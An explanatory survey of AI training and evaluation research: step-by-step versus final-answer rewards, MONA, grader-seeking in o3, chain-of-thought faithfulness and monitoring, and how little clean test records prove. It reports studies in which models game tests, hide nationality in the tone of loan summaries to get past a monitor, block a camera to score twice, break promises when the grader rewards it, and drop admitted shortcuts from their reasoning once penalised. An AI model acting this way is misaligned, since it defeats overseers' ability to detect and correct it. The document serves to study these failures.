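The first two models gave nearly the same number of wrong answers, but the one trained on final answers reasoned badly more often. In one case it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still correctly found that a man uses 12 face masks every two days. The reasoning figures are rough, because the annotators often disagreed. Counting only errors that both annotators saw, the rate is 7.9% for the model trained on final answers and 4.8% for the other. Counting errors that either annotator saw, the rates are 31.7% and 18.0%.

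The outcome reward model did surprisingly well at avoiding faulty reasoning, even though it was trained without step labels. Its scores for individual steps agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warned that the result might not hold outside mathematics. In mathematics a wrong step usually spoils the answer, whereas manipulating a user may raise the user's satisfaction rating.

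*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, reports a larger experiment on harder problems, using about 800,000 human judgements of steps. A model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each reward model picked the solution it rated highest. The process reward model's choice was right for 78.2% of the problems and the outcome reward model's for 72.4%. The most common answer was right for 69.6%. The gap between the reward models grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

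The two reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used their large process reward model to label the solutions. Step labels still gave better results than labels for whole solutions. Whole-solution labels worked better when they came from the large reward model than from an answer key, because the model could reject solutions like the one about the pens. That accounts for part of the advantage of step labels, and the rest comes from knowing where a solution went wrong. On a hard problem, almost every attempt contains an error, so knowing only that an attempt failed is not much help. KataGo's developer had used the same reasoning when he trained the program to predict who would own each point of the board.

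The advantage also held on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, where the process reward model chose correctly for 72.9% and the outcome reward model for 63.8%. Uesato and colleagues had found no such gain in final answers. Lightman and colleagues thought this was because the earlier study had far fewer step labels. Their explanation is plausible, and a smaller comparison of their own also suggests it. But the 2023 result concerns choosing among finished solutions. The model that wrote them did not train on the scores, so it could not learn what the scorer missed.

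### Why DeepSeek used final answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models on a large scale and rejected learned step scores. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, that wrote 16 solutions to each question. A program compared the answers with the key, or ran the code against tests, and also checked the format. Each solution then received an adjusted reward,

(its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation.

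If 4 of 16 solutions are correct and all 16 have the right format, each correct solution gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training uses that single score to make every step of a solution more or less likely, so it would reinforce the two errors about the pens along with the right answer.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also wrote longer solutions and began rechecking its work, although DeepSeek had not rewarded it for doing so. DeepSeek had suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would limit what the model could discover, much as a human reviewer would have rejected AlphaGo's move 37.

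DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in the project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it had trouble defining a single step in general reasoning and judging whether a step was correct. Using a learned scorer also led to reward hacking, where the model raises its score in ways the developer did not intend, and retraining the scorer to prevent this would have complicated the whole process. DeepSeek avoided learned *outcome* scores on reasoning tasks for the same reason. Its experience is therefore stronger evidence for using fixed rules instead of learned judges than for checking answers instead of steps. It did use learned reward models for open-ended requests, which have no answer key, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps of the final stage, because longer use might lead to reward hacking.

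Rewarding only answers left R1-Zero with reasoning that mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For its next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted slightly lower performance.

DeepSeek showed that a model could become very good at mathematics without anybody labelling its steps. It also reported a failed attempt at checking each step, but this did not refute Lightman and colleagues, because DeepSeek did not make the matched comparison that they had made.

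### Can totals replace step labels?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether learning from outcomes has to be harder. In their model, a solution has H steps, each with a hidden reward, and the developer sees only the total. The developer looks for the step rewards whose sums best fit the observed totals, then trains on them as if people had supplied them. The error in the estimated value of a new model is at most proportional to

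H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n).

Here *n* is the number of solutions, |R| is the number of reward functions considered, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures how much more often the new model may take a given step in a given situation than the model that produced the data. Earlier analyses used the corresponding ratio for whole solutions, which can be exponentially larger.

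Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, and that any gap in practice probably comes from the training algorithms. Those factors can still be large. If solutions are twice as long and everything else is equal, a developer needs eight times as many solutions to keep this bound the same. The improvement over earlier analyses is largest when many routes lead to the same situation, as in a board game. In written reasoning, the situation is usually everything written so far, so once two solutions differ, they can't reach the same situation again, and C can be as large as the ratio for whole solutions.

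The theorem is about earning the highest total reward. If that total depends only on the final answer, the solution about the pens earns full marks, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the steps are sound.

Jia and colleagues also studied a popular way to label steps automatically, in which a model completes a solution many times from a given point and the developer counts how often it reaches the right answer. Using that success rate as the reward can favor bad steps over good ones. A blunder that cuts the chance of success from 90% to 80% would score 80, while a good idea that raises it from 10% to 30% would score only 30. They proved that the change in the success rate, here −10 and +20 percentage points, is a sound reward. These labels still come from outcomes, so an incorrect step can get a good label if the model usually recovers from it.

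### Gaming the step score

Step scoring has spread beyond school mathematics. *BioPRM* (2026) describes a model that checks each step of a biology laboratory protocol, identifies the type of error, and gives a verdict on the whole protocol. Learned step scorers do not always work well, though. ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in mathematical solutions. In one comparison, eight of eleven learned step scorers got less than 45 out of 100, while the general-purpose model o1-mini got 87.9.

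*VeriGate* (2026) warns that training against a weak scorer can make a model better at satisfying the scorer without improving its reasoning. Even an accurate scorer can reward the wrong habits if the developer combines its step scores carelessly. If the developer adds the scores, a model can raise its total by restating the question or writing that 2 + 2 = 4. If the developer multiplies them, each extra step scored below 1 lowers the result. Twenty careful steps rated 0.99 each give 0.82, while five less thorough steps rated 0.98 each give 0.90, so the model scores higher by leaving out its working.

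One remedy is to replace the learned judge with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models bring back the gaming that rule-based answer checks had removed, now at every step. It proposes checking each step's output against a declared description. If a step is supposed to return a list of dates, a program can confirm that it did, as Stockfish's script confirms that a line ends in mate. This check does not show whether the dates are correct.

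Other researchers are trying to teach models to judge steps by training them only on outcomes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a checking model that writes an analysis of a solution and then predicts whether the solution is correct. The model is rewarded only when its prediction is right, yet its judgements of individual steps also improve. This resembles what Uesato and colleagues found, and it has the same limit. A checker that spotted both mistakes about the pens and predicted that the answer was wrong would get no reward, because the final answer is correct.

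*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that rewarding each step rules out reasoning shortcuts that rewarding only the final answer allows. In practice, this can work only if the scorer recognises the shortcut.

### Safer, or only more accurate?

Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision was safer as well as more accurate, so developers would lose nothing by adopting it. Their experiment supports only the claim about accuracy. It used mathematics problems, where there is nobody to deceive, no sensor to disable, and a bad step normally makes the result worse. It didn't test the situation that raises the safety question, in which a bad step improves the measured result.

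Uesato and colleagues gave the example of an assistant that talks to the same users many times. If its reward is their overall satisfaction, it can increase that reward by steering them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its own merits, steering them brings no extra reward from their later satisfaction. The researchers had not tested this argument. It also assumes that users can tell what each action does, and they may not be able to tell this from a model's written reasoning.

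### MONA

Scoring each step does not remove the incentive by itself, because ordinary reinforcement learning also credits a step with the rewards that come after it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed breaking this link. Where ordinary training makes an action more likely according to

its own reward + all later rewards,

MONA uses

its own reward + the overseer's approval.

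Training with MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) optimizes only the present step, so any foresight has to come from the overseer. The overseer's approval is an estimate of how useful an action will be later, made without seeing what happens next. A plan that succeeds in a way the overseer did not foresee gets no credit for that success.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Suppose demanding and trivial tests both score 1 for correctness, and the model's code passes half of the demanding ones and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the sum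 of both scores, which is 1.5 for demanding tests and 2 for trivial ones. MONA credits that step with only the correctness score, which is 1 in both cases, so the model gains nothing by making the tests easy.

The results fit this reasoning. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, and its code scored well on them but badly on thorough tests it had not seen. The MONA model had a lower measured score but wrote better code. The researchers had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer because it was already too good at such problems to learn much.

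In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote that the debt-to-income ratio was very low. When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income.

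The monitor, which read everything the model wrote, almost never objected. The ordinary model's decisions got much worse when the researchers swapped the nationalities, which shows that it was using them. The MONA model's decisions didn't get worse, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it, and it still used the hidden code, so the penalty wasn't what had taught it to hide the information.

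The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far ahead used one box to block the camera's view and then scored with both boxes. MONA agents scored once, as intended, provided the approval was accurate enough. They failed to complete the task when the approval was very unreliable.

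The approval has to be a real judgement made in advance. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried replacing it with an automatic estimate. A fixed copy of the model completed the task from each summary, and its result became the approval. The hidden nationality code came back, because the tone of the summary influenced the copy's decision too. Step labels generated automatically by completing a solution many times have the same weakness, so a developer who adopts them for convenience may lose the safety benefit of supervising steps.

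MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output, and a flattering answer can win approval in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as the overseer can reliably judge. Larger steps leave fewer tricks that need several steps, but they make each judgement harder.

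The other drawback is lost performance. A MONA agent earns less measured reward than an ordinary one almost by definition, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough. Their evidence comes from two tasks of two steps each and a toy grid, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how much performance MONA would lose on real work.

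### Pleasing the grader

Besides learning one particular trick, a model could learn the more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this habit in OpenAI's o3. It is hard to detect because a model that does what its users want and one that does what the grader rewards behave identically whenever the two agree.

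To separate the grader's preferences from the users', Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos stating, for example, that the grader favours single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Neither style is better, so if both copies write what their documents say the grader likes, they are following the grader. To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models, each trained to please a different target: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right target, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

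Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law. Their preferences among users, leadership and the law changed little. The rise was clear on two of the four main tasks and smaller or mixed on the other two, and the researchers do not know why.

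A test of honesty showed a larger change. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and it could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. Some copies had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had read the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
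|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was the more honest of the two when its documents said the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it only under those conditions would have concluded that training had improved it. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. The training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

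None of these versions of o3 is the one OpenAI released, and all of them come from one training run. Højmark and colleagues examined whether later versions had absorbed the invented documents better, along with several other explanations, and found that none accounted for the change. They suspect that rewarding outcomes is the main cause. However, they did not test a model trained on step judgements, and such a model also has a grader to please. MONA would stop rewarding the model for preparing a trick that succeeds several steps later, but the model could still earn approval by making the present step look better than it is.

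## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Process-based evaluation of a language model usually means reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, because nobody can review step by step the billions of multiplications behind each word. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer.

A model writes one word or part of a word at a time and calculates each from all the text so far. If it works out 17 × 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it can use both written numbers when it adds them. The written steps can therefore be part of the calculation. But much of the computation is not written down, and training on final answers does not force the written steps to match that computation.

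*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, cites two demonstrations that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that features of a prompt can influence a model's answer without the model's explanation mentioning them. In one test, the right answer to every worked example was A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and gave other reasons for their choice. In 2025 Arcuschin and colleagues found similar behaviour with ordinary questions. Some models answered yes when asked whether one thing was larger than another, answered yes again when the two were swapped, and justified both answers.

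### Hints

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic systematically tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option C. If a model switched to the hinted answer when it saw the hint, the hint had presumably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The rate was often lower for particular kinds of hint, and *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the study's range as 1% to 20%.

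Some of these omissions may be innocent, because a hint can make a model look harder at option C and find good reasons for choosing it. That does not explain the omissions in another experiment in the study, in which the hints pointed to wrong answers that training rewarded anyway. The model learned to follow the hints almost every time, but in most versions of the experiment its reasoning mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

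A larger test gave much higher figures. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) examined 10,276 cases in which hints had influenced 12 models. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them (69.7%). Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a version of DeepSeek-V3.2.

R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's, so much of the difference probably comes from the hints and from what counts as an acknowledgement. The higher average therefore does not show that models' reasoning has become more faithful. Young's main figures also rely on the judgement of one language model, and a second judging method gave an average of 82.6%. The two methods ranked two related models in opposite order. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think scored 81.0% with the first method and 71.9% with the second, while OLMo-3-7B-Think scored 56.9% and 80.2%.

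### Deleted steps

A hint test shows whether a model's written reasoning includes a cause that the researchers planted. Researchers can also test whether a written step mattered by deleting it and checking whether the answer changes.

Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models by removing one sentence of reasoning at a time. On 486 medical questions, removing a sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6-R's answer less than 2% of the time. The table gives the share of deletions that changed the answer for some of the models, where they report it.

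| Model | Film reviews (positive or negative?) | School mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88% | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 40% | 91% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 15% | 5% | under 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11% | 4% | – |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1% | 16% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 9% | – |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that much of the reasoning leading models write is decorative, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models depend on the steps they write. The second conclusion is weakly supported. xAI has not disclosed whether it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode this way, and Basu and Chakraborty classified it as lacking such training based on its behavior in their tests. They also cite a study by Han and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on correct answers made reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful.

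In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller test on 100 questions from the same medical collection, replacing one step at a time with a marker for redacted text. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed, and removing a step improved answers about as often as it harmed them. If the models had relied on these steps, removing them should mostly have made the answers worse.

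Researchers can also alter the reasoning instead of shortening it. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions and found that corrupting the reasoning left accuracy about the same. Asking the models to reason step by step gave no better results than asking for the answer directly. The researchers also changed medically important details in the questions. In 72.9% of cases, the model neither accounted for the change in its reasoning nor gave a different answer.

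Keeping the answer was often reasonable, since two clinicians found it still defensible after 98.5% of the edits behind that figure. But the reasoning did not reflect the change, which is worrying because a doctor who reads it to check a diagnosis needs to know which findings the model took into account.

### Why an unchanged answer proves little

Suppose a model correctly solves the earlier problem about the pens. It writes that the pens cost 12 dollars, and then that 20 − 12 leaves 8. If a researcher deletes the first line, the second still contains the number 12. If the researcher deletes the second line instead, the model can do the subtraction without writing it down. The answer stays at 8 both times, even if the model needed both lines to find it.

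Medical questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. In one of Basu and Chakraborty's examples, a 61-year-old man who had a heart catheter two weeks earlier has mottled skin on his feet, kidney injury and a raised count of one type of white blood cell. The model diagnosed a blockage by cholesterol crystals. Removing the sentence about the blood count from the model's reasoning leaves the count in the question, and the other findings point to the same diagnosis. A doctor who forgot the blood count might well make that diagnosis too.

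Basu and Chakraborty considered this objection, reasoning that if a model has *k* separate routes to an answer, each sufficient alone, deleting one step should change the answer at most 1/*k* of the time. GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on film reviews after 0.1% of deletions, which they say would imply at least 1,000 routes, an absurd number. But their inequality gives a maximum of 1,000 routes, not a minimum. Two complete routes are enough to reduce the rate to zero, since deleting a step from one leaves the other intact.

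Their experiments suggest that redundant evidence affects how often deleting a reasoning step changes the answer. In artificial reviews with a single clue, deleting a step changed Claude's verdict 3% of the time. In reviews with conflicting clues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, it did so 35% of the time. Writing out its reasoning evidently helped DeepSeek-V3.2, raising its accuracy in school mathematics by 55 percentage points, yet deleting any one sentence changed its answer only about 4% of the time.

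A changed answer also does not always mean that the model relied on the deleted sentence. o4-mini changed its verdict on film reviews after 88% of deletions, even though such a model can easily judge whether a review is favourable. The gap in the text may have confused it. OpenAI also keeps o4-mini's raw chain of thought private, so Basu and Chakraborty presumably deleted sentences from an explanation in its reply, which may not match the private reasoning.

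### Reading for signs of misbehaviour

Models can often answer exam questions without writing anything first, so tests that use such questions may understate how much written reasoning reveals about how a model reaches its answers on harder tasks. Researchers at Google DeepMind distinguish reasoning that justifies an answer afterwards from reasoning that the model needs to find the answer. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights July 25*, they argue that sufficiently difficult tasks require reasoning of the second kind. People can therefore read a model's plan for misconduct if the misconduct is so complicated that the model has to plan it in writing.

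Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in March 2025. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, and it learned to pass the tests without solving the problems. They then had GPT-4o, a weaker model, look for this cheating. It caught 60% of the cheating when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it could also read the reasoning.

The monitor in this experiment was weaker than the model it checked, which would make it a poor judge of chess moves. But the model had often written that it intended to get around the tests, so the monitor did not have to work out whether a clever piece of code was sound.

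Written reasoning can also reveal differences between models that produce the same result. In a transcript published by OpenAI, a model that had been told not to use code wrote about using it anyway and questioned whether anyone would know. It then wrote that its use of the tool would be visible, and it complied. A test that checked only whether the model obeyed would have passed it. Its reasoning suggests that it obeyed because it expected someone to notice. If so, it might disobey on tasks that nobody monitors.

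When Anthropic studies transcripts of harmful behaviour, it reads the model's reasoning for signs of whether the model recognised the harm, because a model that misses the harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and goes ahead. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model actually reached its decision, so Anthropic also looks at what the same model did in similar runs and whether its behaviour changed when researchers removed part of the scenario. For example, if a model writes that it deleted a file to save space, researchers can give it plenty of space and see whether it still deletes the file.

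OpenAI later measured the value of written reasoning across a wider range of tasks in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Monitors that read the reasoning generally did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers, and models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. OpenAI also gave reasons to expect this advantage to shrink. For instance, larger models may need to write less, and developers who reward shorter reasoning to save money may get less informative text.

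In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described monitoring a model's written reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity" and asked developers to track and report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning. The co-authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, and included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In September 2026, Constantin reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought OpenAI's new model, Astra, did less of its reasoning in visible text. Results from 2025 may therefore be too optimistic for newer models.

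Researchers still disagree about how far to trust a model's written reasoning. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that their team at Google DeepMind has helped move the field away from the belief that chains of thought are often unfaithful. The hint studies and the monitoring studies are compatible, because a model can leave out a hint that is easy to use and still write down a plan that it needs. A written plan to cheat is good evidence of cheating, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence of honesty.

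### Google's accidental penalty

Google gave the clearest measurement of what happens when training penalises a model's written reasoning. It released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 with a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and a longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They describe a small training run, not part of any released model, in which Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts to a high score but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too.

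Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so a developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

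The 61% is the fall in how often certain words appeared, not in how many shortcuts the model admitted, and the 26% is the rise in the solutions' features. Suppose shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The number the model didn't mention would then have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, which is still most of the total.

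In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the most likely cause of the change. Google reported only one small run of each kind, so the size of the effect may differ in other models. Google cites the result as a reason for its policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning.

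Anthropic has made similar mistakes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such incidents make a model's other tests harder to interpret. Evaluators might miss bad behaviour, or see it and take it for an accident because the reasoning gave an innocent explanation. The paper adds that the claims in Anthropic's risk report rely little on reading the model's reasoning, which limits the damage to them.

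A training penalty can keep a model from mentioning its cheating even if it doesn't target such mentions. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers used openly available models to repeat an earlier experiment on cheating. In some runs they added a KL penalty, a common training term that keeps a model close to its starting version. Those models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem. This may be because the starting version seldom wrote about cheating, so the penalty discouraged the model from mentioning it.

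If developers only read a model's reasoning, training does not reward the model for changing it. But rewarding the model for how its reasoning looks makes training optimize the text like any other rewarded outcome, and by Goodhart's law the text can then become a less reliable guide to how the model reached its answer.

Process reward models also reward written steps. In mathematics, though, they can judge whether a step is correct, and a correct step is part of the work the developer wants. A model penalized for mentioning shortcuts can avoid the penalty by leaving them out of its written reasoning, even if it still uses them. A script can check that a mating line printed by the chess engine Stockfish is legal and ends in mate, but no such script can check whether a sentence states the real reason for a model's answer.

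Developers can also end up rewarding honest-looking reasoning when they only meant to read it. If a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one whose reasoning looks most honest, it has selected for honest-looking reasoning, even though no training reward depended on it. One such choice probably has a small effect, but the effect could build up over many rounds, as the bias towards Fishtest's opening book did.

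### Looking inside the network

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computation, gives researchers evidence that does not depend on the model's own account. In 2025 Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

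Basu and Chakraborty also took measurements inside a model. A language model runs through a series of processing layers for every word it writes. They tested a small model with 28 layers on 15 mathematics problems and found that its preferred answer usually settled by layer 7. They interpret this as a sign that the model commits to an answer early, but layer 7 is early only in the processing of a single word. By the time the model reaches the answer, even its first layers can draw on the whole written solution.

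The comparison of real and shuffled reasoning is more useful. If a model reacts to both in the same way, it is probably not following the content. A DeepSeek-R1 model's attention differed noticeably between the two on four of five tasks, while the smallest model tested showed little difference. This suggests the R1 model was following the content of its own reasoning, though attending to a sentence does not prove the sentence affected the answer.

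For now, these methods work best on narrow questions, such as whether a model's answer was determined before it began to write. Tracing even a short prompt can take a researcher hours and captures only part of the computation. The methods also require access to the model's internal values, which companies rarely give outsiders for their best models. By contrast, Basu and Chakraborty's deletion test costs one or two dollars per model and task, and anyone who can send the model questions can run it.

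## Can test results alone show that a system is safe?

Since a model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer, a developer might prefer to run the model many times and count the failures. Counting works for chess engines because their developers want to know an engine's average score. Each game played by a patched engine adds a little evidence about that average, which includes every point lost to blunders.

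Safety often depends on events too rare to noticeably affect an average. A flight-control program that fails on one flight in a million has a success rate of 99.9999%, and a thousand test flights would almost certainly occur without a failure. The developer needs to know how high the failure rate could be, given that no failures occurred in testing.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use, and the tests are independent and resemble real use. The chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean record reasonably well, set this chance to 5%:

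(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

When a system passes all *n* of its tests, the statisticians' rule of three gives 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on its true failure rate. If the rate were higher than that, the chance of *n* tests without a failure would have been less than 5%.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. At that rate, an AI model used 10 million times a day would fail 30,000 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show this. To lower the bound to one failure a day, a developer would need 30 million tests without a failure.

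The Stockfish patch of May 2025 passed its short test after 31,648 games, which were enough to favour a gain of about one Elo point over no gain. A system that passed the same number of safety tests without a failure could still fail once in about 10,500 uses.

### A million years of testing

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Civil airliners are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this requirement leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

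*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from the same year by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. In testing, its first failure would take an average of ten billion hours to appear, which is 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

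Extrapolation does not save much time. Software usually becomes more reliable as testers find and fix its bugs, so a developer can plot the failure rate after each fix and extend the trend. Butler and Finelli did this for an experimental program and found that it would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but that finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

Engineers can also have three teams write separate versions of a program and let the computer take a majority vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, any two versions will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But some inputs are harder than others, and different teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Suppose two versions instead fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting a century would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the engineers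 might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than independence would predict.

Littlewood and Strigini looked at the same limit from the position of somebody who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate. If the system then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

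t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failure and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. Strong prior evidence of reliability would raise these figures, but such evidence is hard to find. If a company's development method has met the requirement in all ten of its previous projects, a similar calculation gives it an 11 in 12 chance of doing so again. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining a good development record with failure-free tests helps, but not nearly enough to justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

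Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for programs that can be tested much faster than they are used. If a program receives one input a day in real use but takes only a tenth of a second to test on each, about 16 months of testing could show that it meets the requirement. Language models have some of this advantage, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But a person or another program also has to decide whether each output is a failure, and Butler and Finelli noted that this often takes longer than producing the output.

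### Counting crashes

Self-driving cars show how much data it can take to demonstrate safety from test results alone. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to safety*, a RAND Corporation study, that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. This is an application of the rule of three, with each mile counted as a test. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

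Even self-driving cars twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of passing a test that required 275 million miles without a death. A comparison that allows for some deaths takes longer. Kalra and Paddock found that if the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, showing the difference would take about 5 billion miles, or 225 years for a hundred cars, with only a 50% chance of success.

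In 2016, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares its crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are approximate because they are calculated from Waymo's rates and percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
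|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |

Chance cannot explain differences of this size. The comparison has other weaknesses, though most are small next to a reduction of 82% or more. Human drivers fail to report about a third of their injury crashes to the police. Waymo corrects for this in the last row but not in the other two, where the missing crashes probably make human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so the table shows that Waymo's cars are safer than the current mix of drivers, which is a lower standard than a careful, sober driver.

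Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths alone statistically, so it counts them together with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. With so few expected, even a large improvement could be hard to distinguish from luck. Serious crashes in a single city present the same problem. In an earlier update, Waymo reported none in Atlanta, where a typical driver would have had about 1.2 over the same miles. A driver of exactly average safety would have a 30% chance of also having none.

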